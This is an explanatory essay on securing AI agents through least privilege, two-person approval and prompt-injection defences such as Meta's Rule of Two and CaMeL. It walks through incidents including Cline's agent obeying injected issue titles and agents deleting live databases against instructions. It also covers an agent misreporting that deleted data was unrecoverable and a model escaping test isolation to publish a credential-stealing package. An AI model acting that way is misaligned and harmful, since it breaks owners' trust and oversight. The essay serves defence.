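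Each reviewer in this experiment also wrote the final program, which nobody checked afterwards. Under a dynamic rule, a reviewer who changes the code becomes a contributor and can no longer approve that version. SLSA would also require a review of the new lines. A reviewing agent should therefore be allowed only to comment and refuse. It then cannot break a working program, and it cannot add code to the release even if a planted instruction takes it over.

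### The proposal that Wikimedia declined

After the March incident, a volunteer named Pine proposed requiring two people to approve every change to a sitewide script. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *For very high-risk actions, require approvals from 2 distinct people* (2026), Pine argued that this would reduce the danger from a compromised account or computer and one person's typing errors. The requirement could later extend to other powerful actions, such as assigning sensitive rights.

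Pine changed the title to require approvals from two people instead of two accounts. Because one person can own several accounts, Pine suggested that software look for signs that the same person controls both, using the tools Wikimedia already has for investigating such cases. A public log would name the approvers, and a private log would hold their network addresses.

Several volunteers objected that small wikis may have nobody qualified to review a change. People who maintain scripts across many wikis would have to wait for a review at each one. A supporter replied that the requirement could be off by default and apply only to medium and large wikis, or that an interface administrator from any wiki could confirm a change. An opponent rejected the second idea because an administrator from a small wiki might approve code for a large one. The same opponent thought large wikis didn't need the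 proposal, since their administrators already discuss changes on talk pages. Pine answered that a second review would still reduce the risk there.

Others doubted the quality of the second approval. Some interface administrators copy code they don't understand, and a second one might not understand it either. Friends might approve each other's changes to avoid a quarrel. One participant saw no reason to believe that the rule would have prevented the March incident, because the employee "could have easily gotten a colleague to turn the second key". Pine replied that the second person should act like an engineer reviewing a colleague's code and share responsibility for a careless approval.

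Participants also raised practical objections. The software would need something like FlaggedRevs, a MediaWiki extension for reviewing edits, which one participant called a headache. Another asked supporters to show first that any wiki's community wanted the feature, since it would make volunteers' work much harder. The Wikimedia Foundation's developers preferred to spend the next few months on re-authentication. Pine conceded that the idea had little support, and the ticket is now marked "declined".

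### Which objections apply to a company running agents

A company can assign and pay a second reviewer, so the shortage of volunteers mostly doesn't affect it. Delay may be a bigger problem, because agents produce changes faster than people can read them. If a company's agents open 60 pull requests a day and a review takes ten minutes, a second human review of each would take ten hours. If only five of them change release scripts, permissions or the skill catalogue, a second review of those five takes 50 minutes. The company should reserve the second review for such changes.

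The objection about the colleague is partly right, since a colleague might well have agreed to a test of some scripts. But the employee never proposed the edit to the sitewide script, so a colleague reviewing that edit would have seen an unexpected change that nobody could vouch for. Likewise, asking a second person whether an agent may use a skill adds little, but showing that person the exact code before release can stop an attack that the first person never noticed.

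A second approval from someone who cannot read the code only adds delay, so a company should name qualified reviewers for each kind of change. Where it has enough of them, it should assign them at random so that authors cannot pick friendly colleagues. It can also occasionally submit a harmless test change with an obvious fault and count how many reviewers approve it. This would give the company its own estimate of p, and of b if two people review the same test separately.

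In an emergency, waiting for a second approver can prolong the damage. The company can let one person disable a skill or restore a version that two people have already approved, while still requiring two approvals for anything new. An attacker who took over that person's account could interrupt the service or bring back an old security hole, but could not release their own code.

A developer who works alone can still validly object that she has no reviewers. She can publish from a separate account and wait a day before each release, which gives her a chance to notice mistakes. For a package that many people install, she would need a second maintainer to get the protection of two-person approval.

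## Security failures where one account held every step

Some companies with enough engineers to appoint a second approver have still let one account or token both write and release code, or let an agent delete live data on its own. In the five incidents below, from July 2025 to October 2026, narrower rights would probably have prevented most of the harm. A second approver would have helped only where nobody could bypass the approval.

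### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's programming assistant, is available as an extension for Visual Studio Code, with its source code public on GitHub. The service that builds the extension held a GitHub token that could change this code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) calls the token "inappropriately scoped". The release process automatically included the code changed with this token, so the token alone was enough to write code and have it sent to users.

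An attacker used the token to add code that reached users in version 1.84.0. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code ran when the extension started and tried to call Amazon Q's command-line agent. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) adds that the attacker wanted to delete users' files and cloud resources. The call failed because the code contained a syntax error, and AWS concluded that the code had changed nothing on customers' systems.

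AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. Its bulletin lists no new approval step for releases.

Only the attacker's own mistake protected users. If the build service only needed to read the source code, a read-only token would have prevented the attack. A second approver would probably have stopped it too, because anyone reading the change before release could easily notice commands to delete files.

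### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a free tool for managing large software projects, and developers install its packages about 6 million times a week. Its maintainers already separated writing code from approving it. Every pull request needed approval from the owners of the affected code, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the project's account of the attack. But anyone with write access to the repository could also publish a release without approval.

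Three settings made this possible. A workflow that checked pull request titles could run text in them as commands. Workflows could change the repository as well as read it, which was GitHub's default until February 2023, when GitHub made read-only access the default for new repositories only. A program could also start the publishing workflow through GitHub's API.

The attackers used an outside pull request with commands in its title to obtain a GitHub token. They used it to start the publishing workflow with an altered script, which sent them the project's token for npm, the registry that distributes the packages. On 26 August they used the npm token to publish malicious versions directly, bypassing the project's release process.

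The malicious versions stayed on npm for four hours. On each computer that installed one, a script searched for passwords and keys, tried to use any AI tools the victim had installed, such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded what it found to a public GitHub repository. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* counts more than 1,400 such repositories.

According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the maintainers added the faulty workflow on 21 August, and security researcher Adnan Khan publicly warned of it about six hours later. The maintainers tried to undo the change the next day, but the workflow remained accessible, and the attackers used it on 24 August.

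Nx has since stopped using npm tokens. The registry now accepts releases through a verified connection to the project's pipeline, and a person must approve each release with two-factor authentication. Workflows for pull requests from outside contributors also need approval before they run. Strumpflohner does not state that the approver of a release must be someone other than its author, so one person may be able to do both.

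Read-only permissions would probably have prevented the attack, because the commands in the title could not have altered the script. A second approver would have helped only if the publishing workflow had to wait for approval before it received the npm token. Approval after that would have been too late, because the attackers could also use the token from their own computers.

### Cline, February 2026

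On 21 December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source programming agent, set up a workflow in which Claude read and responded to each new issue (a bug report or request) on the project's GitHub page. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands.

The agent could not change the source code and had no permission to publish. But its workflow shared a cache (a store of files kept for reuse) with the workflow that published a test version every night and held the publishing tokens. An attacker who controlled the agent could plant files in the cache and wait for the nightly workflow to run them. The tokens for the test version could also publish the regular one, because the editor marketplaces issue tokens for a publisher rather than for one extension, and on npm both versions of Cline's command-line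 program belonged to the same package. The agent therefore had authority over releases in the sense defined earlier.

Khan, who had also warned about Nx, found the flaw. *Clinejection*, a post on his blog adnanthekhan, describes tests on a copy of the repository in which an issue title contained an instruction to install a package, and Claude followed it every time. He reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times. Cline acted only after he published his findings on 9 February.

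Within 30 minutes Cline removed the workflow and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The page staff used to check their work showed no active tokens, and on 11 February Cline assured Khan that all the old ones were invalid. On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The only change from the previous version was that it also installed another agent, OpenClaw.

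This version was available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads. Rizwan is too generous in considering the harm low and OpenClaw no security risk on the grounds that it is a legitimate program. Cline users had not chosen to take the risk of running OpenClaw, and @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, an article in a Japanese trade publication, mentions a case in which an OpenClaw agent sent out a private key after it read an email with hidden instructions.

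Cline no longer lets an agent handle issues, and it plans to give any future automation read-only access without a shell. Workflows that publish releases no longer use the cache, and npm releases no longer depend on long-lived tokens. When staff replace a credential, they must now test that the old one has stopped working.

The attack could not have started if the agent had no shell, which it didn't need for sorting issues. Khan recommended limiting the agent to reading files and using the few GitHub commands it needed. A second approver would not have been enough. Cline told Khan that regular releases already needed a maintainer's approval, but npm accepted the stolen token without that approval. Deleting the right token would also have prevented the release of 17 February, though that is neither least privilege nor separation of duties.

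Cline's plugin for JetBrains editors, by comparison, had its own repository and publishing credentials. The flaw did not expose these, and an audit found no unauthorised versions of the plugin.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how the programming agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups with no attacker involved. The agent did this with one request to Railway, the cloud provider that stored them.

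PocketOS had created the token used in that request for managing its web addresses. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) quotes Crane as saying that the company would never have stored the token if it had known the token could also delete live data. Railway kept the backups in the same storage volume as the database, so one token could delete both.

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misinterpreted a routine task. Railway's interface did not require confirmation before the deletion. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, and the latest backup that PocketOS could recover on its own was three months old. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Railway also applied its 48-hour deletion delay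 more widely, which gives customers time to cancel deletions.

A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion of the live database. Approval by a second person would also have prevented it if Railway had enforced that step, because anyone at PocketOS would have recognised the request as a mistake.

In July 2025, an agent at Replit, a service for building software with AI, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing the service. @IT reports that he had told the agent 11 times not to change anything and that it destroyed more than 1,200 records. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Replit used the same database for previews, tests and the live application. Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, although the application was only a demonstration. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but according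 to Fortune (2025) he recovered it himself.

Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable", according to NDTV, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. That separation would have prevented the deletion, because the agent would have been working on a test copy.

In December 2025 an Amazon engineer used the company's own agent, Kiro, to fix a minor bug in AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend. Kiro had an operator's rights and decided to delete and rebuild the live environment. @IT reports that the service was down for 13 hours in one Chinese region. Tech Trenches' *The $6.3B Binance Hack Started With Familiar Mistakes* reports that Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and now requires peer review for access to live systems. A reviewer might have refused that access for a minor bug, but an agent that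 could only propose a fix would not have needed it.

### Binance, October 2026

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion in digital assets from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's initial report. An engineer's device held a credential that could deploy containers. A new container could reach the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets, so anyone with the credential could also move money.

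In September the attackers posed as company executives with a false job offer, and an engineer downloaded their malicious coding assignment to a work computer. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices, where they found the credential. Nine days later they deployed a container with a script that began the theft. According to Tech Trenches, the attackers took most of the money within twenty minutes, and pausing withdrawals did not stop the transfers because they had given themselves rights over a wallet that were recorded on the blockchain.

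By 3 November Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, less than half of the total. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) cautions that this money may not have returned to Binance, and that Binance's report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself.

Binance rebuilt the affected wallet system, its internal AI tools and its access controls, and replaced the engineers' devices and credentials, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). In late November, co-chief executive Yi He said the company had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI and would again limit employees to the information their jobs require. This remark does not establish that the loosened permissions made the theft possible. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee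 Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) also reports that Binance invited three outside security companies to audit it.

Narrower rights could have stopped the attackers at two points. The AI tool did not need to give someone at one engineer's computer control of other people's devices, and the deployment credential did not need to work next to the signing service. Requiring a second approver might not have stopped them, because they already controlled three engineers' devices. If the approver had been one of those engineers and had approved deployments from the same device, the attackers could have given both approvals. To prevent this, the approver would have had to confirm the deployment on a separate device that ran no other software.

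### Narrower rights or a second approver

| Incident | What one account or token could do | Narrower rights | A second approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Change code that went into a release automatically | Enough, if the build service only needed to read the code | Probably enough, if they read the change |
| Nx | Change a workflow and obtain the token for publishing | Probably enough | Enough only if the workflow had to wait before it received the token |
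| Cline | Run a stranger's commands and, through a shared cache, reach the publishing tokens | Enough to stop the known route | Not enough, because npm accepted the token without the approval |
| PocketOS | Manage web addresses and delete the live database with its backups | Enough | Enough, if Railway enforced it |
| Binance | Deploy software that could reach the signing service | Probably enough, but the investigation continues | Uncertain, because the attackers controlled three engineers' devices |

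Narrower rights look more effective in this table partly because most of these accounts had rights nobody intended them to have. Cline did not mean to let its issue agent influence releases, and PocketOS did not know what its token could do. The companies could have removed these rights without hindering anyone's work. A second approver matters more for rights that an account needs, such as the right to publish Nx.

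Approval has to be enforced where the harmful action happens. Nx and Cline both had people approving changes or releases on GitHub, but the packages reached users through npm, which required only a token to publish. For PocketOS, approval needed to be enforced at Railway's interface, and for Binance, at the signing service.

The approver also has to notice a bad request. @IT describes an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5 percent when it appeared after more than 50 prompts. If two such people had to approve each command and erred independently, about 75 percent of the dangerous commands would still get through.

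The experiment tested people approving their own agents' commands, so a colleague reviewing one unusual request may do much better. Claude Code's automatic check, which uses a model to classify each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic sells Claude Code and ran the test, but the result suggests that companies should screen routine commands with such a check.

Neither least privilege nor separation of duties works if an agent can obtain an account that the agent's owner doesn't manage. Trent recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During a security test, the model Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet because its isolation had failed. It wrote a package that stole credentials, registered its own account with the PyPI registry and published the package. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran it. Only a working network restriction could have stopped this.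 Requiring a second approval for Anthropic's own releases would not have helped, because the agent used none of Anthropic's publishing accounts.

### Incident reports as evidence

These cases are known because something went wrong. They show that attackers and agents can misuse such combinations of rights, but not how often this happens or how often companies that separate duties suffer the same losses. Suppose 1,000 companies let one account write and release code, and 20 of them have an incident. Another 200 separate these duties, and 4 have an incident. The rate is 2 percent in both groups, but a list of incidents would contain five times as many companies from the first. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker, also with no total to compare them with.

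Much of the evidence comes from the companies, whose first statements can be too reassuring. On 23 July 2025 AWS wrote that someone had attempted an unapproved change to the Amazon Q extension and that it had not affected users. Two days later AWS stated that the malicious code had been distributed with the extension. Cline also had to correct its assurance to Khan within a week. Outsiders can't check some of what the companies know, such as what their logs contain, so readers have to use the companies' accounts, preferably the later versions.

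Outsiders also have interests. Khan warned that millions of developers were in danger. That was a fair estimate of how many might have received a malicious update, but the one unauthorised release was downloaded about 4,000 times. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway for his company's loss, but the company contributed to it by storing the token where an agent could use it.

Incident databases help people find cases but do not always confirm them. The AI Incident Database's entry on Cline repeats claims from five reports, including Khan's article and Cline's own post-mortem, without testing them. The OECD labels its summary of the PocketOS case as AI-generated and says that such entries do not represent the OECD's official views. The summary mentions significant data loss, although Railway recovered the data. Press reports also differ on details that matter for identifying the missing control.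 The National writes that the attackers used Binance's AI tool to take over two engineers' wallets, while The Block and Tech Trenches say they took over the engineers' devices.

Trent describes an intrusion that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker hijacked a programming assistant's session at a software provider, and a worm then spread through about 100 of the provider's internal repositories. Trent does not name the provider or list what the stolen tokens could do, so readers cannot tell from this account whether narrower tokens would have contained the worm.

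The answers in the table also depend on how well the course of each attack is known. They are strongest for Nx, whose maintainers traced the attack step by step and found that it needed write access to the repository. They are less certain for Cline, because nobody has established how the person who published version 2.3.0 obtained the token. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February, and he considers the issue agent the most obvious way in, though not a proven one. The answers are weakest for Binance, whose description of the attack still awaits independent review. An attacker who finds one route closed may also look for another, as those who targeted Binance did. According to The Block, they had infected a different engineer's computer in June through a tampered installer. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, and three months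 later the attackers tried a job interview instead.

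## Dividing the powers of an agent with many tools

Suppose the developer who installed the PDF skill now runs a small web shop with a colleague. Her agent reads customers' mail, edits the shop's private code repository and deploys the website. She also wants it to use a community skill called site-news, which turns a list of recent changes to the shop into a news page. The agent needs all of these rights over a week, so removing excess permissions doesn't solve the problem. But she can make sure that no single session has all of them.

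### Rights that are harmless alone

A stranger hides an instruction in a message to the shop. If the agent can only summarise that message for the developer, obeying the instruction does little harm. If it can also read the rest of the mailbox, it can collect password-reset codes but can't pass them to the stranger. Once it can also send mail, open a web address or change a public page, it can pass them on. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison warns against this combination of private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside.

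An attacker may also want to change something rather than steal it. If a planted instruction reaches an agent that can deploy the website, the attacker can alter what customers see without learning any secret.

Reviewing tools one at a time misses these combinations. Badhe and Tiwari list "unsafe composition" as a separate attack, in which individually harmless skills form a harmful sequence. An agent with 12 tools has 220 possible sets of three, too many to review by hand. It is easier to label each tool with the dangerous properties it brings to a session, then check which of those properties the session has in total.

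### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, uses three such properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent must have "no more than two" of these three properties within a session. If a task requires all three and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context window, it should not operate autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

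Let P(t) be the set of properties that tool t brings. A session s with tools t₁ to tₙ then has

P(s) = P(t₁) ∪ … ∪ P(tₙ),

and the rule is |P(s)| ≤ 2 unless someone supervises the session. The shop's mailbox brings both A and B, because it holds strangers' text and private messages. Deployment brings C, so the developer's agent breaks the rule with only two tools.

The Rule of Two closely resembles the mutually exclusive roles in some access-control systems, which let an administrator name a set of conflicting roles and forbid anyone to activate all of them in one session. The rule applies this restriction to three roles. The agent may read mail in one session and deploy in the next, just as a team member may write one change and approve another. The agent cannot deploy anything from the mail session, however badly the model judges, although two sessions of one model don't provide two independent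 judgements.

Meta gives three ways to make a mail agent comply. The agent can read messages only from trustworthy senders, which removes A. It can work in a test environment without sensitive data, which removes B. Or it can send new messages only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. For an agent that changes a company's internal systems, Meta suggests removing A by filtering everything the agent reads by author and having people review material that the filter wrongly blocks.

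An agent may also change which properties it has during a session. It can start with internet access and no private data, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages stay in the agent's context. If the agent could communicate externally again after reading private data, an instruction from one of those pages could still make it send the data out. Meta doesn't detail how to make the switch safely.

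The blog post mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) welcomed the rule as a hard boundary. Meta's diagram, reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every pair of properties "Safe", which is too strong. The PocketOS agent needed only B and C to delete the live database, with no attacker involved. An agent with A and C can post spam or deface a page without any private data. Meta is more careful in its text, where it warns that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or the milder effects of prompt injection, and that it supplements least privilege without replacing it.

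Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objects that the rule either limits what the agent can do or shifts the burden to the user, who must approve its actions. Both points are true, and people in the Claude Code experiment rarely refused a dangerous command. But the rule reduces the number of approvals, because only sessions with all three properties need them.

A more serious weakness is that the rule applies to each session separately. Cline's issue agent had no permission to publish, but it could leave files in a cache that the publishing workflow later opened. Starting with a fresh context gives little protection if the new session reads what the old one wrote, so the developer also has to control what passes between sessions.

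### CaMeL, step by step

Operating system designers faced a similar problem earlier. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) traces the solution to a 2003 design by Provos and colleagues. In that design, one privileged program does the sensitive work, and unprivileged programs can reach it only through a narrow interface.

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing an agent's powers between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model processes untrusted text without access to tools. The privileged model never receives the quarantined model's output and can only refer to it by name, for example by instructing the software to display "email-summary-1".

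This stops an instruction in the text from starting a new action, but the text can still corrupt a planned one. If the user asks the agent to send Bob a document and take his address from the meeting notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") addresses this flaw. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

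1. The privileged model sees only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the last email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, a program that carries out the code line by line, fetches the email and stores it in a variable. It attaches labels, called capabilities, that record where the data came from and who may read it.
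3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a value in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so the address is untrusted too.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

If the email contains an instruction to deploy a new website, nothing happens, because no line of the program deploys one. If the email supplies a false address, the policy stops the message at step five.

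The labels also control secrets. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the usual rule for data z that a program derives from x and y:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

In the shop, the developer and one customer may read that customer's mail, and the developer and her colleague may read the private code. Only the developer may read both, so the agent cannot send the customer a reply that draws on the code unless she approves it.

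### What CaMeL gives up

CaMeL makes an agent more secure, but the agent completes fewer tasks. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without any defence, the agent completed 61.9 percent of the tasks and 41.5 percent of the attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.9 percent of the tasks. CaMeL's own paper reports roughly 35 percent, and Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to allowing CaMeL three attempts at a plan instead of ten. They were also testing a competing design, but even 35 percent is little more than half the completion rate without a defence.

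CaMeL fails mainly on tasks where untrusted text determines the next step, because the privileged model has to write its program before any model reads that text. Suppose a customer writes that the shop's checkout page fails when the basket contains a gift card. The privileged model can plan to read the message, but it cannot plan the repair without knowing which page is broken. Hu and colleagues tested complete separation, in which the acting model receives nothing from the bug reports, on 232 such repair tasks from real GitHub projects. The model repaired none of the bugs, while an undefended agent repaired 61.2 percent.

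Somebody must also write the policies and keep them current. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this, along with the risk that users will tire of approval requests. Willison, who has worked in software security for two decades, says he finds such policies hard to think through.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison exaggerates the loss of function. Benchmarks let an undefended agent act without approval, but products such as GitHub Copilot ask a person before most consequential actions. They therefore count the tasks an agent can complete within a given number of approvals. With no approvals and OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, an ordinary agent that must ask before each consequential action completed 24.3 percent of the AgentDojo tasks, while FIDES, a Microsoft design similar to CaMeL, completed 50.1 percent. Such a design can mean less work for a developer who would otherwise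 approve every deployment by hand, though it does less than an agent she lets act unsupervised.

### How later designs recover lost tasks

The later designs differ mainly in which information from untrusted text reaches the part that acts. Jacob and colleagues allow numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, since none of these can carry a freely worded instruction. For a bug report, the quarantined agent returns the type of bug, the number of the suspicious file and the lines to examine. A separate planner, which never reads the report, uses those details to write three repair plans. A judge that reads the report returns only the number of the best plan. Jacob and colleagues also built agents for shopping and for arranging meetings by email, and none of their attacks succeeded against any of the three defended agents.

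An attacker can still choose among the permitted values. For example, a false report might send the agent to the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues exclude such misleading inputs from their guarantee. The "plan-then-execute" pattern in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) has the same limit because it fixes the sequence of tool calls but lets untrusted text influence their arguments.

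Twin Agent allows short pieces of free text to pass between two agents. An Explore Agent reads the bug report and follows a Safe Agent, which can change code but never sees the report. At each step the Explore Agent may send a hint of at most 100 characters, and a detector blocks hints that look like attacks. The pair repaired 62.5 percent of the 232 bugs, slightly more than the undefended agent, and prepared attacks succeeded in none of the tasks, compared with 97 percent without the defence. On AgentDojo, the pair completed 62.9 percent of the tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but completion on the tasks involving Slack fell from 90.5 to 66.7 percent.

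Hu and colleagues then wrote attacks specifically for their own design. The Explore Agent forwarded a malicious hint every time, and in 11 of the 232 tasks, or 4.7 percent, the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action. When they repeated those 11 tasks five times each, no attack succeeded. This shows that success depends partly on chance, but an attacker can also try repeatedly. If each bug report had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 20 would succeed is about 62 percent. The extra agent also roughly doubled the cost of each task. Twin Agent therefore recovers most of the lost function by giving up CaMeL's guarantee.

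Kolluri and colleagues keep the guarantee but ask for a person's approval less often. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and takes into account which data is untrusted and which actions the policy would block. Suppose a legitimate email contains a to-do list with ten items that each need a consequential action. An agent that reads the list as untrusted text needs ten approvals. Prudentia can instead ask the user once to vouch for the email, then carry out all ten. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1 percent of the AgentDojo tasks without any approval. With o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals across the benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks.

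One approval for ten actions also makes a single mistake more harmful. If the user vouches for an email without noticing a planted instruction, the agent will treat that instruction as trusted. The test results depend on the assumption that people would stop harmful actions.

Agents that work by clicking on a screen are harder to divide, because a button's position is known only when the page appears. In the shop, this would matter if the hosting company offered only a web control panel. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that writes a program with branches for everything it expects, such as a cookie notice. The resulting agent kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading undefended models. An attacker cannot add a branch but may influence which one the program takes, for example with an advertisement that looks like a cookie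 notice and leads to a malicious site.

Error messages between agents can also carry instructions. If a malicious agent reports that a step failed and suggests running a script, the planner may follow the suggestion. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) lets the failing agent choose only from a fixed list of reasons for the failure. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer blocked 92.3 percent of attacks and completed 64.3 percent of harmless tasks. ControlValve, an earlier defence that restricts which agents may run and communicate, blocked 69.8 percent and completed 54.3 percent. Kaer doesn't prevent an agent from misusing tools it legitimately has.

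In 2,240 AgentDojo runs, no attack succeeded against the September design in *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026). The agent using this design completed 88 of 120 harmless tasks, but the undefended agent in the same test completed only 9 of the 120, so the comparison cannot show how much the defence reduces task completion.

For the developer, the most important limitation of these designs is the assumption that the tools can be trusted. Kolluri and colleagues make this assumption, as CaMeL does, and they exclude malicious tool descriptions. A community skill breaks that assumption. If the privileged model reads SKILL.md before it writes its plan, the skill's author can add lines to the plan, and the interpreter will execute them. The developer therefore has to treat the skill as untrusted text, like a customer's mail.

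### What official and professional guidance asks for

The US agency NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* in January 2026. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report that respondents widely agreed that basic security principles remain relevant but need adapting to agents. The summary records respondents' opinions and doesn't set requirements.

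According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the most frequent requests in the responses included least privilege across tools and code, a separate identity and narrow credentials for each agent, and a layer of rules that a program enforces without relying on a model's judgement. OpenAI's guide for companies similarly calls for access controls that stay effective even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

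The guidance from CISA and the NSA covers particular failures, such as confused deputies and tokens that need not expire. OWASP, a software security foundation, lists tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and supply-chain weaknesses in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026. These sources support dividing the shop's agent into several identities, but the developer still has to decide where to divide it.

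Cybersecurity Dive reports that BSA, a software industry group, told NIST that agents' switching between tools makes "static policy enforcement" difficult. This is a real problem for one agent that does everything, but a much smaller one if each session has a fixed set of tools and the agent changes sessions when it changes tasks.

There is also disagreement about who may supervise an agent that has all three properties. Meta hopes that other models can eventually supervise it where asking a person for approval would be disruptive. Willison distrusts such defences because, if a filter catches 95 percent of attacks, an attacker can look for the other 5 percent. A model is useful as an extra check, but it should not be the only safeguard against a planted instruction reaching the live website until it withstands repeated, deliberate attacks.

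Some practical questions remain open. Brennan, Milner and colleagues, lawyers at Hogan Lovells, note that NIST, in a concept paper on agents' identities, asks developers how to apply least privilege to unpredictable behaviour. The Technology Policy Institute reports that Anthropic and Microsoft consider the federal definitions of a security incident unsuitable for cases where an authorised agent causes harm. Similarly, if the shop checks its logs only for intruders, it would miss harm done by its own agent, because those actions would come from the shop's own accounts.

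### The shop's sessions

The table shows one way the developer and her colleague could divide the work. It leaves out the connection to the company that runs the model, which the agent's software makes from outside the containers.

| Session | Account | Tools | Network access | Token lifetime | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Reads the support mailbox | Read one conversation, fill in a form, draft a reply | Mail server | 1 hour | The developer, for each reply |
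| Coding | Writes to draft branches of one private repository | Edit files, run tests in a container | Code host | 1 hour | Both people, before a change enters the main branch |
| site-news | None | Read the list of changes, run the skill's script, write one file | None | No token | Both people, for the finished page |
| Deployment | Publishes one website and cannot delete data | A fixed program without a model | Code host and hosting company | 10 minutes | Both people, through their approval of the exact version |
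| Administration | Installs skills and changes rights | Used by the developer, without an agent | Code host and settings pages | 15 minutes | The colleague |

The mail session has properties A and B, and can communicate externally only through the developer. The coding session has B and C but reads no text from customers. The site-news session reads a stranger's instructions but has no private data, because the list covers only changes the shop is about to announce. Deployment has B and C but uses no model that a planted instruction could influence.

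A credential broker holds the mail token and gives the agent one conversation at a time. If a customer's message persuades the agent to put private data into a reply, the draft can contain only data from that customer's conversation. A program sends the approved draft to the address the original message came from, so the agent cannot choose the recipient.

Information from the mail session reaches the coding session through a form like the one Jacob and colleagues designed. If the form offers a choice of four problem types, 200 website pages and three urgency levels, it can be filled in 4 × 200 × 3 = 2,400 ways, so it carries about 11 bits of information. A free-text hint of 100 characters can carry about 650 bits, enough for a sentence containing an instruction. If a problem doesn't fit the form, the developer reads the message and describes the problem to the coding agent in her own words.

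The sessions share no cache or working folder. As in Kaer, a session that fails returns one of a few fixed codes, such as "tests failed". The page that site-news writes never enters the coding agent's context. A program reduces the page to plain text, puts it into a template and shows it to both people.

### A malicious skill in each setup

Suppose site-news is malicious and the colleague who reviewed it didn't notice. In the undivided setup, one agent works under the developer's account with access to her mailbox and tokens and an open network connection.

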